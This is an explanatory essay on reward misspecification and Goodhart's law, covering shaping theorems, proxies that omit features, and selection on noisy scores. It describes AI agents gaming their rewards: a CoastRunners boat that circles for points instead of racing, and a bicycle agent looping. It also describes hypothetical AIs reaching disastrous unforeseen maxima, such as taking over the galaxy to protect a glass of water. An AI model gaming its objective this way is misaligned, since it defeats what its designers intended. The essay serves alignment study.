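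Suppose an agent riding a bicycle earns 1 point for each step towards the goal and 0 for each step away. A loop of ten steps towards the goal and ten steps back earns 10 points and returns the bicycle to where it started, so the agent can repeat it. If the goal is 1,000 steps away, riding straight there earns 1,000 points plus any reward for arriving. Circling earns half a point per step on average, so it reaches 1,000 points after 2,000 steps and then keeps earning.

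Whether a stronger optimiser would fix the circling therefore depends on how long a ride can last. If every ride ends after 1,000 steps, riding straight to the goal gives the most reward, and a stronger optimiser could find that route. If rides can last much longer and the reward for arriving is small, the plan with the most reward is to ride 999 steps and then circle just short of the goal.

Later designers have guarded against such loops. *ELLA* (2021) describes a method that gives an agent a bonus for completing smaller tasks on the way to a larger one, and cites the circling bicycle as a reason to cap the bonus for each smaller task in each episode. *Learning to Navigate in Cities Without a Map* (2018) describes an agent that earned early rewards once it came within 200 metres of its destination. It could collect them only once at each place and only while getting closer. This prevented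 loops, but an agent could still sometimes earn slightly more by taking a longer route, so the objective remained partly misspecified.

### Bonuses that cancel out

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a general way to add rewards without changing which policies are best. The designer chooses a potential Φ, a function that gives each state a number, such as minus the distance to the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives the bonus

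F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, a number up to 1 by which the objective multiplies rewards for each step of delay.

To see why this works, add up the discounted bonuses over T steps. The potential of each state in between appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so nearly everything cancels and the total is

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

The first term shrinks to zero if γ is below 1, the potentials are bounded and the run never ends. This leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Every policy gains or loses the same amount, so the best policies stay the best. In tasks that end, the designer has to set the potential of the final state to zero, or the bonus will depend on where the agent finishes.

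With γ = 1, the bonuses around any loop sum to zero because the loop ends in the state where it began. If the bicycle's potential is minus its distance from the goal, each step towards the goal gives +1 and each step away gives −1, so ten steps each way add up to zero.

With γ below 1, an agent can receive a positive bonus for standing still without standing still becoming the better choice. At γ = 0.99, a bicycle standing still 100 steps from the goal receives a bonus of 1 at every step, which adds up to 100 after discounting. Riding straight to the goal also earns a discounted total bonus of 100, so the two differ only in the original reward for arriving.

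Ng and colleagues also proved that this form is necessary if nothing more is known about the task, since any other added reward may make a worse policy optimal. They traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to bonuses that lacked this form. *Bicycle Acrobatics with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), on a robot that learns bicycle stunts, applies this lesson by basing its main progress term on the change in distance to the goal at each step, so moving back cancels the reward for moving forward. But designers usually combine such a term with others. The reward in *CycleRL* (2026), for instance, combines a bonus for staying upright with terms for speed and heading and penalties for abrupt control, and the paper still counts reward shaping among the important engineering decisions.

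The theorem guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, so if faults in the original objective made that policy bad, it is still bad afterwards.

The theorem also doesn't guarantee faster learning. Many reinforcement learning methods keep Q-values, which are running estimates of the total reward that will follow each action. *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) proved that an agent with a potential-based bonus makes the same updates as one that has no bonus but starts with Q-values based on the potential. The bonus therefore works like a first guess about which states are promising, which saves time if the guess is good but has to be unlearned if it is bad.

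The guarantee doesn't cover an agent that stops short of the optimum. Suppose an agent in Lehman and Stanley's hard maze plans only ten steps ahead, with minus the distance to the goal as its potential. The bonuses over those ten steps add up to γ¹⁰Φ(s₁₀) − Φ(s₀), so the agent favours whichever plan brings it closest to the goal by the tenth step. It may therefore drive into the dead end, even though the bonuses don't change which complete route is best. *Keeping Your Distance* (2019) reports that simple rewards for closeness often fail this way because learning can get stuck in local optima.

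### The CoastRunners boat

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that awards points for hitting targets along the course but not directly for progress round it. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect how well the boat raced. Instead of racing, the trained agent circled in a lagoon and knocked over three targets each time they reappeared. While doing this, it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track.

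The circling boat scored on average 20% more than human players and, according to OpenAI, more than is possible by completing the course in the normal way. Switching to ordinary racing would therefore have lowered its score. This is evidence against the common description of the boat as stuck in a local optimum, which suggests that a better optimiser would have finished the race.

It is less clear whether circling was the global optimum. DeepMind (2020) describes the points for hitting targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy to going in circles, but OpenAI's evidence only compares circling with human play and with a normal finish. A tighter loop might score more, and so might circling for a long time and then racing to the finish. Ruling out every such policy would take a proof or a much wider search, and OpenAI published neither. It also didn't report testing small changes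 to the boat's behaviour, so the evidence doesn't show that circling was a local optimum either.

The evidence does show that a policy that never finished the race scored higher than normal racing. The score also can't be a potential-based bonus, because each circuit of the lagoon returns the boat and the targets to where they were but leaves the agent with more points.

### Accurate reward models that teach slowly

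People who train language models face a similar choice when they pick a reward model. They usually judge reward models by accuracy, the share of pairs of answers that the model ranks in the right order. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin et al., 2025) shows that a language model trained with an accurate reward model can still improve very slowly.

The speed of training depends on the size of the gaps between scores, which accuracy does not measure. Policy-gradient training changes an answer's probability faster when its reward is further from the current average. If nearly all the language model's current answers receive almost the same reward, the landscape is nearly flat and training makes little progress. Razin and colleagues measure the spread of rewards by their variance.

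In this invented example, a language model starts out equally likely to give any of three answers.

| Answer | True value | Reward from the accurate model | Reward from the less accurate model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.02 | 0.9 |
| B | 9 | 0.01 | 1 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The accurate model ranks all three pairs correctly, while the less accurate one ranks B above A. Yet at the same learning rate, training on the less accurate model at first raises the average true value about 60 times as fast, because it gives a strong signal against C. A designer with a small training budget would do better with the less accurate model.

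One could fix this example by multiplying the accurate model's rewards by 50, and GRPO does something similar when it divides by each group's standard deviation. But rescaling also magnifies any errors in the small differences between scores. A single multiplier may not suit every language model either, because the variance depends on which answers a model tends to give. Razin and colleagues show that a reward model can work well for one language model but leave another with an almost flat landscape. Their experiments, with models of up to 8 billion parameters, agreed with the theory.

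The less accurate model loses its advantage if training continues for long enough. Training on the accurate model's rewards eventually settles on answer A, worth 10, while training on the less accurate model's rewards settles on answer B, worth 9. The loss is small only because the less accurate model swapped the order of two good answers. If it had given its highest reward to a rare and worthless fourth answer, a long enough training run would have settled on that answer, even though a short one might hardly have produced it.

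## What the best point of an incomplete objective looks like

The third premise of the hopeful argument is that the proxy's global optimum is good by the true objective. This can be false if the proxy leaves out things that matter. Researchers have worked out what the best point of such a proxy looks like. Some of their examples have no bad local optima, so the results there can't be due to a weak optimiser.

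### Features that share a budget

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, describe the state of the world as a list of numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Each feature has a lower bound, the worst level it can reach. Raising any feature uses some of a shared, limited resource, and states that need more than is available are out of reach. The true objective increases with every feature. The proxy includes only some of the features and increases with each of those.

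In their main example, a system recommends videos or articles. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. The squares of the four levels can add up to at most 100. This limit represents users' limited attention and limited screen space. Revenue is easy to measure and well-being is very hard to measure, so the designers include only revenue and engagement in the proxy.

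Suppose that revenue and engagement start at 2, diversity and well-being start at 6, and no feature can fall below zero. The true value is 16 and the squares add up to 80, below the limit of 100, so the optimiser can at first raise revenue and engagement without lowering anything else. If it then cuts diversity and well-being equally, the true value peaks at 20, when all four features equal 5. This is the best possible state, but its proxy score is 10. The proxy can reach 14.1 if diversity and well-being fall to zero, but the true value is then also 14.1, lower than at the start.

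These starting levels are invented, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's simulation shows the same pattern. The true value rose at first, levelled off and then dropped quickly. It ended below its starting level whichever two features they put into the proxy.

### Why unmentioned features end at their lower bounds

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove in four steps that if the optimiser settles at the proxy's best point, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lower bound.

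1. Suppose the proxy is at its maximum while some unmentioned feature is still above its lower bound.
2. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because it doesn't depend on this feature, and some of the budget becomes free.
3. Spend the freed budget on a feature the proxy does mention. Costs change smoothly, so some small increase is affordable.
4. The proxy score is now higher than before, so it wasn't at its maximum.

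The argument holds for any search method and doesn't use the true objective, but it depends on the shared budget, which ensures that cutting one feature frees resources for another. For instance, the cleaning robot that was rewarded only for the attic and the bedroom gains nothing by making a mess in the kitchen if this saves it no time. So the theorem covers omitted features that compete with those in the proxy for resources, and omitting other features is less risky.

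The theorem alone doesn't show that the outcome is bad, because sometimes the best state under the true objective also has the unmentioned features at their lower bounds.

### Happiness and beauty

Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, asks under what conditions maximising a proxy does harm. Neth's main example has two features, which could be happiness (x) and beauty (y). The true value is x + y, neither feature can fall below 0, and the budget is

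2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20.

The proxy is x alone, perhaps because nobody knows how to measure beauty.

The true value, x + y, is largest when the product of 2ˣ and 2ʸ is largest, because that product equals 2ˣ⁺ʸ. Two positive numbers that add up to 20 have the largest product when both are 10, so the best state has x = y = log₂10, or about 3.32, and a true value of about 6.64. The proxy is highest when beauty falls to 0. Beauty then still uses 2⁰ = 1 of the budget, so happiness can rise to log₂19, or about 4.25, which is also the true value.

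Every local optimum of the proxy is also a global optimum here, because the feasible states form a convex set and the proxy is linear. A hill climber that can move in any direction therefore reaches the proxy's maximum from any starting point.

Whether the optimiser does harm depends on where it starts. It loses 1.75 from (3, 3), which is worth 6, but gains 0.25 from (2, 2), which is worth 4.

The starting point also affects how the true value changes along the way. Suppose the optimiser leaves beauty alone until the budget runs out. From (2, 2), it raises happiness to 4, which uses the whole budget and brings the true value to 6. From (3, 3), the true value peaks at 6.58, then falls back to 6 as the optimiser reaches the same state, (4, 2). From there, gaining the last 0.25 of happiness means losing 2 units of beauty.

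### When nothing limits the loss

In this example, the loss stops at 1.75 because beauty can't fall below 0. The table shows what happens with other lower bounds.

| Lower bound of beauty | Happiness at the proxy's best point | True value | Change from (3, 3) | Change from (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.00 | 6.00 | 0 | +2.00 |
| 1 | 4.17 | 5.17 | −0.83 | +1.17 |
| 0 | 4.25 | 4.25 | −1.75 | +0.25 |
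| −1 | 4.29 | 3.29 | −2.71 | −0.71 |
| −10 | 4.32 | −5.68 | −11.68 | −9.68 |

Moving the bound from 0 to −10 raises the proxy's maximum by only 0.07 and lowers the true value by almost 10.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the condition under which the loss can grow without limit like this. The condition, which Neth calls Compactness, is that for every number u, the set of feasible states with a true value of at least u is compact when the lower bounds are ignored. Here, compact means that the set includes its own boundary and doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any one direction leads to a state that is infeasible or bad. The happiness example meets the condition. Neither feature can exceed log₂20, about 4.32, so in a state with a true value of at least u, neither can be below u − 4.32.

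If Compactness holds, then for any fixed proxy that omits a feature, and for any value u, a low enough lower bound on an omitted feature guarantees that the true value ends at u or below. Compactness ensures that, among the states with true value at least u, one has the highest proxy score. If the bound is low enough, the optimiser can reduce the omitted feature slightly from that state and use the freed resources to increase a feature the proxy includes, which raises the proxy score. The new state then scores higher than every state with true value at least u, so its own true value must be below u. The same holds for every state that scores at least as high as the new one, including the proxy's best state.

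Diminishing returns are a common reason for Compactness to hold. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true value that one more unit of budget spent on that feature would add. At (4, 2), a little budget spent on beauty adds four times as much true value as the same amount spent on happiness, but the optimiser moves budget from beauty to happiness. They prove that Compactness follows if each feature's sensitivity never rises and tends to zero as the feature grows, and if the cost and the true objective meet some technical conditions.

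Neth gives a case where Compactness fails and optimising the proxy does no harm. The budget is x + y ≤ 5, the true value is x + 2y, and the proxy is y. If x has a lower bound of b, the optimiser lowers x to b and raises y to 5 − b, which gives a true value of 10 − b. This is the highest true value the budget allows, and it rises as b falls.

### Two objections and two replacements

Neth argues that Compactness is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because it doesn't guarantee harm under the lower bounds that actually apply. The happiness example satisfies Compactness, yet the optimiser that starts at (2, 2) ends up better off. The theorem shows only that harm would follow if beauty could fall far enough.

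Compactness is too strong because it rules out any true objective with a limit on how bad things can get. Suppose the true value is 1/(1 + e^(−(x+y))), which always lies between 0 and 1. This ranks all states exactly as x + y does, so the same proxy leads from (3, 3) to the same worse state. But every feasible state now has a value of at least 0, so the set for u = 0 includes them all, even those with beauty at minus a billion. That set stretches to infinity, so Compactness fails. This is less surprising because Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell wanted to know when losses are unlimited, which they can't be under a bounded objective.

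Neth proposes two conditions that ask for less.

- Minimal Balance: in every affordable state with the highest possible true value, at least one unmentioned feature is above its lower bound.
- Actual Balance: some unmentioned feature is above its lower bound at the start, and every affordable state with that feature at its lower bound is worse than the start.

Here "affordable" includes respecting the lower bounds. Minimal Balance guarantees that the proxy's best point falls short of the true optimum, because the proxy's best point puts every unmentioned feature at its lower bound and the true optimum does not. Actual Balance guarantees that the proxy's best point is worse than the starting point. The table applies the three conditions to the happiness example.

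| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Compactness, with true value x + y | Holds | Holds |
| Compactness, with the bounded version | Fails | Fails |
| Minimal Balance, with either version | Holds | Holds |
| Actual Balance, with either version | Holds | Fails |
| Effect of maximising the proxy | Harm | Benefit |

Only Actual Balance separates the two starting points. With beauty at 0, the best feasible state is worth 4.25, which is below 6 but above 4.

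Minimal Balance is still useful for deciding whether to seek a better objective. The proxy's best point falls 2.40 short of the true optimum, which Neth calls the ideal proxy loss. Finding and maximising the true objective is worthwhile if doing so uses up less than 2.40 in value, even from (2, 2), where the proxy already brings a small gain.

Neth thinks that Actual Balance often holds in practice. A university department that measures research success by counting publications might gain from slightly less significant papers if it published many more of them. But if it let significance fall to the minimum, no number of papers would make up for the loss. This is plausible, though assuming Actual Balance comes close to assuming the conclusion. To know that it holds, the designers need to know that no achievable amount of what they measure could compensate for losing something they don't measure.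 The theorem is useful because it reduces the problem to this one judgement, which the designers can make by comparing states with the present, without an exact scale of value.

All these results describe the state that an optimiser approaches in the long run, but not how quickly it gets there, so a department could count publications for ten years and benefit throughout. Neth accepts this limit and suggests stopping whenever the true value begins to fall. In the happiness example, this would stop the optimiser that started at (3, 3) near its peak of 6.58. But somebody has to notice the fall, which is hard when the proxy was chosen because nobody can measure the true value. The damage may also appear late or have another cause.

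### Proxies that mention every feature

One obvious remedy is to add the missing feature to the proxy, even with a rough weight. In the happiness example, the proxy x + wy has its best point where 2ʸ is w times 2ˣ. With a weight of a quarter, that point is (4, 2), worth 6, so an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) breaks even. With a weight of a tenth, it ends at a state worth 5.05. Beauty needs only part of its proper weight here because each extra unit of happiness takes more resources than the last.

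Other errors can lead to the worst outcome even when there are few of them. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) consider a finite set of states that people rate from 0 to 1. Training ensures that the agent's ratings match the human ones in all but a small share of states. They call the agent's ratings catastrophic if every optimiser, as it grows stronger, brings the expected human value down to the lowest level in the set. If people rate no state 1 and don't rate all states the same, a single error can be enough, because the agent may rate the worst state 1. If people rate some states 1 and use at least three different ratings, it takes one more error than there are states rated 1, because the agent must also undervalue each of those states.

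In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction. Each switch sends one train straight on or makes it turn, and the trains crash if both turn.

| Setting | Human value | Agent's value |
|---|---|---|
| Both trains go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both trains turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

Suppose a hill climber changes one switch at a time and starts with both trains going straight. Changing either switch lowers its score, so it stays at this local optimum, which is a good state. A search of all four settings selects the crash, which is the global optimum but the worst state available, even though the proxy in this case leaves nothing out.

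A designer could check four settings by hand. With twenty switches there are more than a million settings, and an error in one can be enough to do damage, although an error that gives a middling state a middling value is harmless. Cross and colleagues prove only that values with a harmful error could pass the test. They do not estimate how likely training is to produce such values. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead examines how much information a safe proxy would need.

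### Falling returns without local optima

Reinforcement learning also involves a tradeoff, since an agent that takes one action more often must take others less often. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues, 2024) uses this to explain why the true objective can rise and then fall during training.

The analysis uses Markov decision processes, in which an agent moves between states by choosing actions, and the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Each policy is described by how often it takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. A policy's return, which is its expected total of discounted rewards, is then the sum of these frequencies, each multiplied by the reward for taking that action in that state.

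The return is therefore a linear function of the frequencies. The frequencies that an agent can achieve form a convex set with flat sides, called a polytope. As in the happiness example, this means that every local optimum in the set is global. (Training usually adjusts a network's weights instead of the frequencies themselves, and the landscape of the weights may still have bad local optima.)

In the following invented example, an agent chooses repeatedly among three actions. The last two columns give alternative sets of true rewards.

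| Action | Proxy reward | True reward, first version | True reward, second version |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 3 | 10 |
| B | 8 | 10 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At first the agent takes each action a third of the time. The steepest way to raise the average proxy reward is to cut C and give two thirds of the freed time to A and one third to B. When C reaches zero, the agent takes A about 56% of the time and B about 44%. In the first version, its average true reward has risen from 4.3 to 6.1. After that, the agent can raise its proxy reward only by shifting time from B to A, although B's proxy reward is almost as high as A's and its true reward is much higher. Moving all the time to A raises the average proxy reward from 9.1 to 10 and lowers the average true reward from 6.1 to 3.

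The same thing can happen in larger problems. Karwowski and colleagues treat each set of rewards as an arrow pointing in the direction in which its return rises fastest. They remove any part of the rewards that can't affect how policies rank, then measure the angle between the arrows for the proxy and true rewards. The angle is zero exactly when both sets of rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the example, it is about 54° in the first version and 32° in the second.

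If the angle between the proxy's arrow and the true objective's arrow is below 90° and the agent starts away from the sides of the polytope, climbing in the proxy's direction at first raises the true return too. When the path reaches a side, it has to turn and run along it, which may lower the true return. This can happen only if the angle between the two arrows is larger than the angle between the proxy's arrow and a line perpendicular to the side. The proxy's slope gets gentler after each turn, so the true return is more likely to fall the further the optimiser goes.

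### How often the true return falls

Karwowski and colleagues tested this in small simulated problems, including grids, random networks of states and branching trees. For each problem, they drew a true reward and a second reward at random, then mixed the two in different proportions to get proxies at a range of angles to the true reward. They trained on each proxy with increasing optimisation pressure and recorded the true return.

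In 19.3% of the experiments, the true return reached a peak and then fell. When the proxy was closer to the true reward, the fall was smaller and the peak tended to come later. The fall was also smaller for agents that gave less weight to future rewards, while the number of states made little difference.

The experiments show that a fall can be fairly common in problems where the optimiser has no local optima to get stuck in. The 19.3% figure doesn't measure how often proxies fail in practice. People choose proxies more carefully than by drawing them at random, but they also apply them to much larger problems. The figure also includes even tiny falls, and a policy past its peak may still be better than the one training started from.

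### A rule for stopping early

Karwowski and colleagues also derive a rule for stopping training before the true return can fall. The designer has to choose an angle θ at least as large as the angle between the proxy and the true reward, but nobody has to monitor the true objective, which the rule Neth suggests would require. Before each step, the designer calculates the slope of the proxy return along that step, which is the increase in proxy return divided by the distance the frequencies would move. Training stops as soon as this slope is less than sin θ times the proxy's steepest slope in any direction.

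The threshold is set here because below it, some set of true rewards within the angle θ would give a lower return after the step, while above it none would. If the slope never increases along the path, as in steepest ascent, the rule picks the policy on the path with the best worst-case true return.

In the three-action example, the slope after C reaches zero is 19% of the steepest slope, which is the sine of about 11°. A designer who allows for an angle larger than 11° will stop training there. In the first version of the true rewards, stopping keeps the average at 6.1 when further training would have lowered it to 3. In the second version, stopping leaves the average at 6.9 when further training would have raised it to 10. The proxy and the path are identical in both versions, so the rule has to stop training at the same point in both.

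In the experiments, this cautious rule prevented every fall in the true return, but it gave up an average of 10% to 44% of the true reward, depending on the type of problem. The loss was smallest in random networks of states and largest in grids with a cliff that the agent could slip over. Karwowski and colleagues note that training slightly past the stopping point would improve the true return for most of the reward functions within the angle. They recommend the method for cases where avoiding a fall in the true return is essential.

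The guarantee also depends on how accurately the designer estimates θ. If the estimate is too small, the true return may fall as far as it would have without the rule. Designers could estimate the angle by having experts judge some of the agent's behaviour, but this requires some of the work that the proxy was meant to save.

### Unforeseen maxima

Writers on AI risk described bad global optima informally before these models existed. Arbital's *Unforeseen maximum*, an entry in an online encyclopaedia, gives the example of a programmer who tells an AI to produce smiles. Of the plans the programmer thinks of, making people happy produces the most smiles, and it is also a good thing to do. But the AI searches a larger set of plans, including one to turn all the matter within reach into tiny smiling faces, which would produce far more smiles and be a disaster.

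The entry's other example comes from a 2009 talk in which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed that an AI should maximise its gains in compressing the data it senses. He expected this to lead to science and art, since both reveal patterns. Yudkowsky replied that the AI could do better by building a device that encrypts very regular streams of ones and zeros and then reveals the key. Each key would make a lot of apparently random data compressible.

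Whether a maximum is unforeseen thus depends on the designer as well as the proxy, since someone else might have thought of the same option. At the railway junction, a designer who considers only the three settings without a crash will conclude that the agent's values are safe. Arbital suggests that people are prone to this mistake because they look for plans that are good by their own standards, and so overlook plans that are both strange and bad.

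Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem makes some of these maxima easier to foresee. In the first example, a designer can see the danger without imagining tiny smiling faces, by noticing that the proxy leaves out people's lives and that matter and energy used to keep people alive could go into producing smiles. The theorem is less useful for the encrypted streams. Schmidhuber could use it to see that an AI might neglect art and science if they used up resources, but not to predict what the AI would do instead.

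*Most Functions Have Undesirable Global Extrema*, an online essay, makes the broader claim that most objectives short enough to write down have undesirable global optima. In one example, an AI maximises the probability that a particular glass is full of water, which it might do best by taking over the galaxy and building a huge structure to protect the glass. The essay supports its claim with examples like this and objections to possible fixes, but it doesn't define a way of counting functions, so "most" has no definite meaning.

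A reader commented that maximising a function can be very hard, and the essay's author agreed that an AI often couldn't reach the global maximum. The author restated the risk as an overlap between plans that the AI can carry out and plans that score highly but turn out badly. Plans in that overlap needn't be near the maximum. This version fits the happiness example better, because an optimiser that starts at (3, 3) makes the world worse than it was at the start as soon as it passes (4, 2), when 2 units of beauty still remain.

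## How selecting on a proxy enlarges its errors

The proxies in the last section were wrong in some fixed way, such as leaving out beauty. A proxy can also be right on average, with errors that are as likely to raise a score as to lower it. These errors still matter to anyone who picks the highest-scoring option, because an error that raised its score has often helped it win.

### The optimiser's curse

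Suppose three options are all worth 0, and each one's score is its true value plus a random error drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets 0. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the optimiser's curse in 2006.

The mistake does no harm here because the three options are equally good. Now suppose the true values also vary, with the same standard normal distribution as the errors but independently of them. The score is the sum of the true value and the error, so an option that scores p has a true value of p/2 on average, and error accounts for the other half.

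| Number of options | Average score of the best | Its average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 |

The option with the highest proxy score out of 1,000 is worth 2.3 less than its score suggests, but still 2.3 more than an option picked at random. A larger search increases both the shortfall and the gain.

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law. An independence-free and paradigm-agnostic formalisation*, extend this to errors that are correlated with the true value. Let a be the variance of the true value, b the variance of the error and c the covariance between them. If everything is normal, the options that score above a high threshold m have an average true value of about

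m(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

With a = b = 1 and c = 0, this is m/2. If c is below −b, meaning that good options tend to get low errors, the selected options are worth more than the threshold, so the disappointment can disappear. The average true value falls as m rises only if a + c, the covariance between the score and the true value, is negative. Higher scores would then go with worse options even before any selection, and the score would not be a proxy under Laidlaw and colleagues' definition. So as long as everything is normally distributed, selecting harder on a proxy that meets this definition keeps raising the average true value.

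### Whether the curse makes optimising worse than not optimising

Arbital's entry on "Goodhart's curse" combines the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law. It warns that a powerful AI maximising a proxy for human values will tend to seek out places where the proxy is too high. The normal example shows this effect, with the winner's average error growing from 0 to 2.3 as the number of options rises from one to 1,000. This growth in error does not by itself mean that the optimiser ends up worse off than someone who never optimised.

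If a proxy's errors are independent of the true values, they can waste the optimiser's effort but can't make its choice worse, on average, than a random one. Suppose an option worth 5 and an option worth 3 get errors from the same distribution. The better option is then at least as likely to pass any given threshold, so the options that pass are at least as good, on average, as the whole set. The same reasoning applies to best-of-n, and it holds for any distribution of errors as long as the average true value is finite.

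The curse can still do harm when acting on a score means giving something up. Suppose that adopting any of the 1,000 options uses up 3 units of value and doing nothing uses up none. The best option scores about 4.6, so an optimiser who trusts the score adopts it and loses about 0.7 on average, when doing nothing would have avoided the loss. Smith and Winkler recommended using Bayesian methods to discount estimates before comparing them. Here that means halving each score, which lowers the best option's score to about 2.3, less than the 3 units that adopting it uses up. Halving leaves the order of the 1,000 options unchanged, so it matters only when comparing them with something whose value is better known.

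### A rare output with the highest score

Selecting on a proxy can do worse than choosing at random when the proxy's errors favour bad options. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives an example with a language model that has three possible outputs. The proxy is 60% true acceptability and 40% a feature that people rewarded in the training data but that has no real connection with quality.

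| Output | Chance per draw | True acceptability | Proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 0.02 | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The proxy correlates with true acceptability at about 0.88 under ordinary sampling, but its global optimum is C, the worst output.

Best-of-n selects C if it appears at all, which has a probability of 1 − 0.98ⁿ. It selects B only if every draw is B, which has a probability of 0.49ⁿ, and otherwise selects A. The expected acceptability is therefore

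0.4 + 0.5 × 0.98ⁿ − 0.3 × 0.49ⁿ.

| Draws | Chance of selecting C | Expected proxy score | Expected acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.552 | 0.743 |
| 4 | 8% | 0.613 | 0.844 |
| 19 | 32% | 0.626 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 87% | 0.637 | 0.466 |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 0.640 | 0.400 |

The first few draws help because they usually replace B with A and rarely find C. Expected acceptability peaks at four draws, and from 19 draws onwards it is lower than with no selection. Between four and 100 draws, the expected proxy score rises by only 0.024 while expected acceptability falls by 0.378.

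Drawing more options raises the winner's score, which helps if higher-scoring options are better on average. This is true at every score in the normal example, but here the average true value rises from 0.6 to 0.9 as the score goes from 0.48 to 0.62, then drops to 0.4 at the top score.

The rarer the bad output is, the more draws it takes for the damage to appear. If C had a probability of one in a million and A and B were equally likely, best-of-1,000 would have an expected acceptability of almost 0.9. Expected acceptability would fall below that of a single draw only after about 357,000 draws. A designer who tested the system with 1,000 draws would probably see nothing wrong.

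Gans uses the example to study training with a KL penalty, which developers commonly use to keep a model close to its starting behaviour. The model maximises

expected proxy score − β × KL(π‖π₀),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. The solution multiplies each output's original probability by exp(score/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. With β = 0.05, expected acceptability is 0.857, slightly above the peak for best-of-n. It drops to 0.784 at β = 0.01 and 0.555 at β = 0.005, and approaches 0.4 as β goes to zero. The penalty helps in this example, but only if the designer makes it strong enough.

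### Light and heavy tails

Even independent errors can cancel the benefit of selection if very large ones are common enough. This depends on the tail of the error distribution, which is how quickly the chance of an error above x shrinks as x grows. The tail is heavy if this chance eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as 1/x³ does. The normal distribution has a light tail.

Suppose an option scores 10, and the score is the sum of its true value and an error. If both are standard normal, a true value of 5 with an error of 5 is about 70 billion times as likely as a true value of 0 with an error of 10, because two fairly large values are much more likely than one enormous one. If the error has a heavy tail and the true value has a light one, an extremely high score most likely comes from an option with an ordinary true value and an enormous error.

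In the table's invented example, half the options are worth 0 and half are worth 1. The normal and exponential errors have a variance of 1. The power-law errors are always at least 1, exceed x with probability 1/x³, and have a variance of 0.75.

| Options kept, by score | Average true value, normal error | Average true value, exponential error | Average true value, power-law error |
|---|---|---|---|
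| All | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.88 |
| Top 10% | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Top 1% | 0.95 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.97 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Top millionth | above 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.51 |

With power-law errors, mild selection gives the best result of the three levels and extreme selection the worst. An overall correlation doesn't reveal this, because the proxy with power-law errors correlates slightly better with the true value (0.50) than the proxy with normal errors does (0.45).

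El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, proved similar results for true values spread evenly between 0 and 1. They measured the correlation between proxy and true value among only the highest-scoring options. With exponential errors, this correlation falls to about zero, so further selection is useless. They call this the weak form of Goodhart's law. With power-law errors, the correlation becomes negative, so further selection does harm, which they call the strong form.

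The correlation turns negative under a power law because the higher the threshold an error must exceed, the further it exceeds it on average. In the table's example, errors above x average 1.5x. A worthless option needs an error above 11 to score above 11, so the worthless options that pass have an average score of 16.5. An option worth 1 needs an error above only 10, so the options worth 1 that pass have an average error of 15 and an average score of 16, which is lower than the worthless options' average.

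Normal errors do much less harm than power-law errors. As selection gets stricter, the correlation between the proxy and the true value among the top options still goes to zero, but very slowly, and the average true value keeps rising if the true values are normal too. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this case benign. For a proxy with an overall correlation of 0.99, El-Mhamdi and Hoang's estimates suggest that selecting fewer than the top 14% could be counterproductive under power-law errors. Under normal errors, the correlation among the selected options stays well above zero until the selection is stricter than roughly one in 50 billion.

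A proxy can remain useful under strong selection if the true values have a heavy tail. El-Mhamdi and Hoang find that when both the true values and the errors follow power laws, the result depends on which tail is heavier. When the true values have the heavier tail, the highest scores mostly belong to exceptional options, and the correlation between score and true value among those options approaches 1. When the errors have a much heavier tail, this correlation becomes negative, though it may do so only under very strict selection. In one of their numerical examples, the harm began only when selection reached about one option in 4 million.

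### Errors that depend on the true value

With independent errors, the worst outcome in the limit is losing everything that selection had gained. El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that dependent errors can do unlimited damage. In their example, the true value is at most 0 and has no lower limit. The error has mean zero and the same variance at every true value, so the usual checks for bias and typical error size would find no difference between good and bad options. Only the error's tail differs, becoming slightly heavier as options get worse. As selection strengthens, the highest scores therefore come increasingly from terrible options, and the average true value of the selected options falls without limit.

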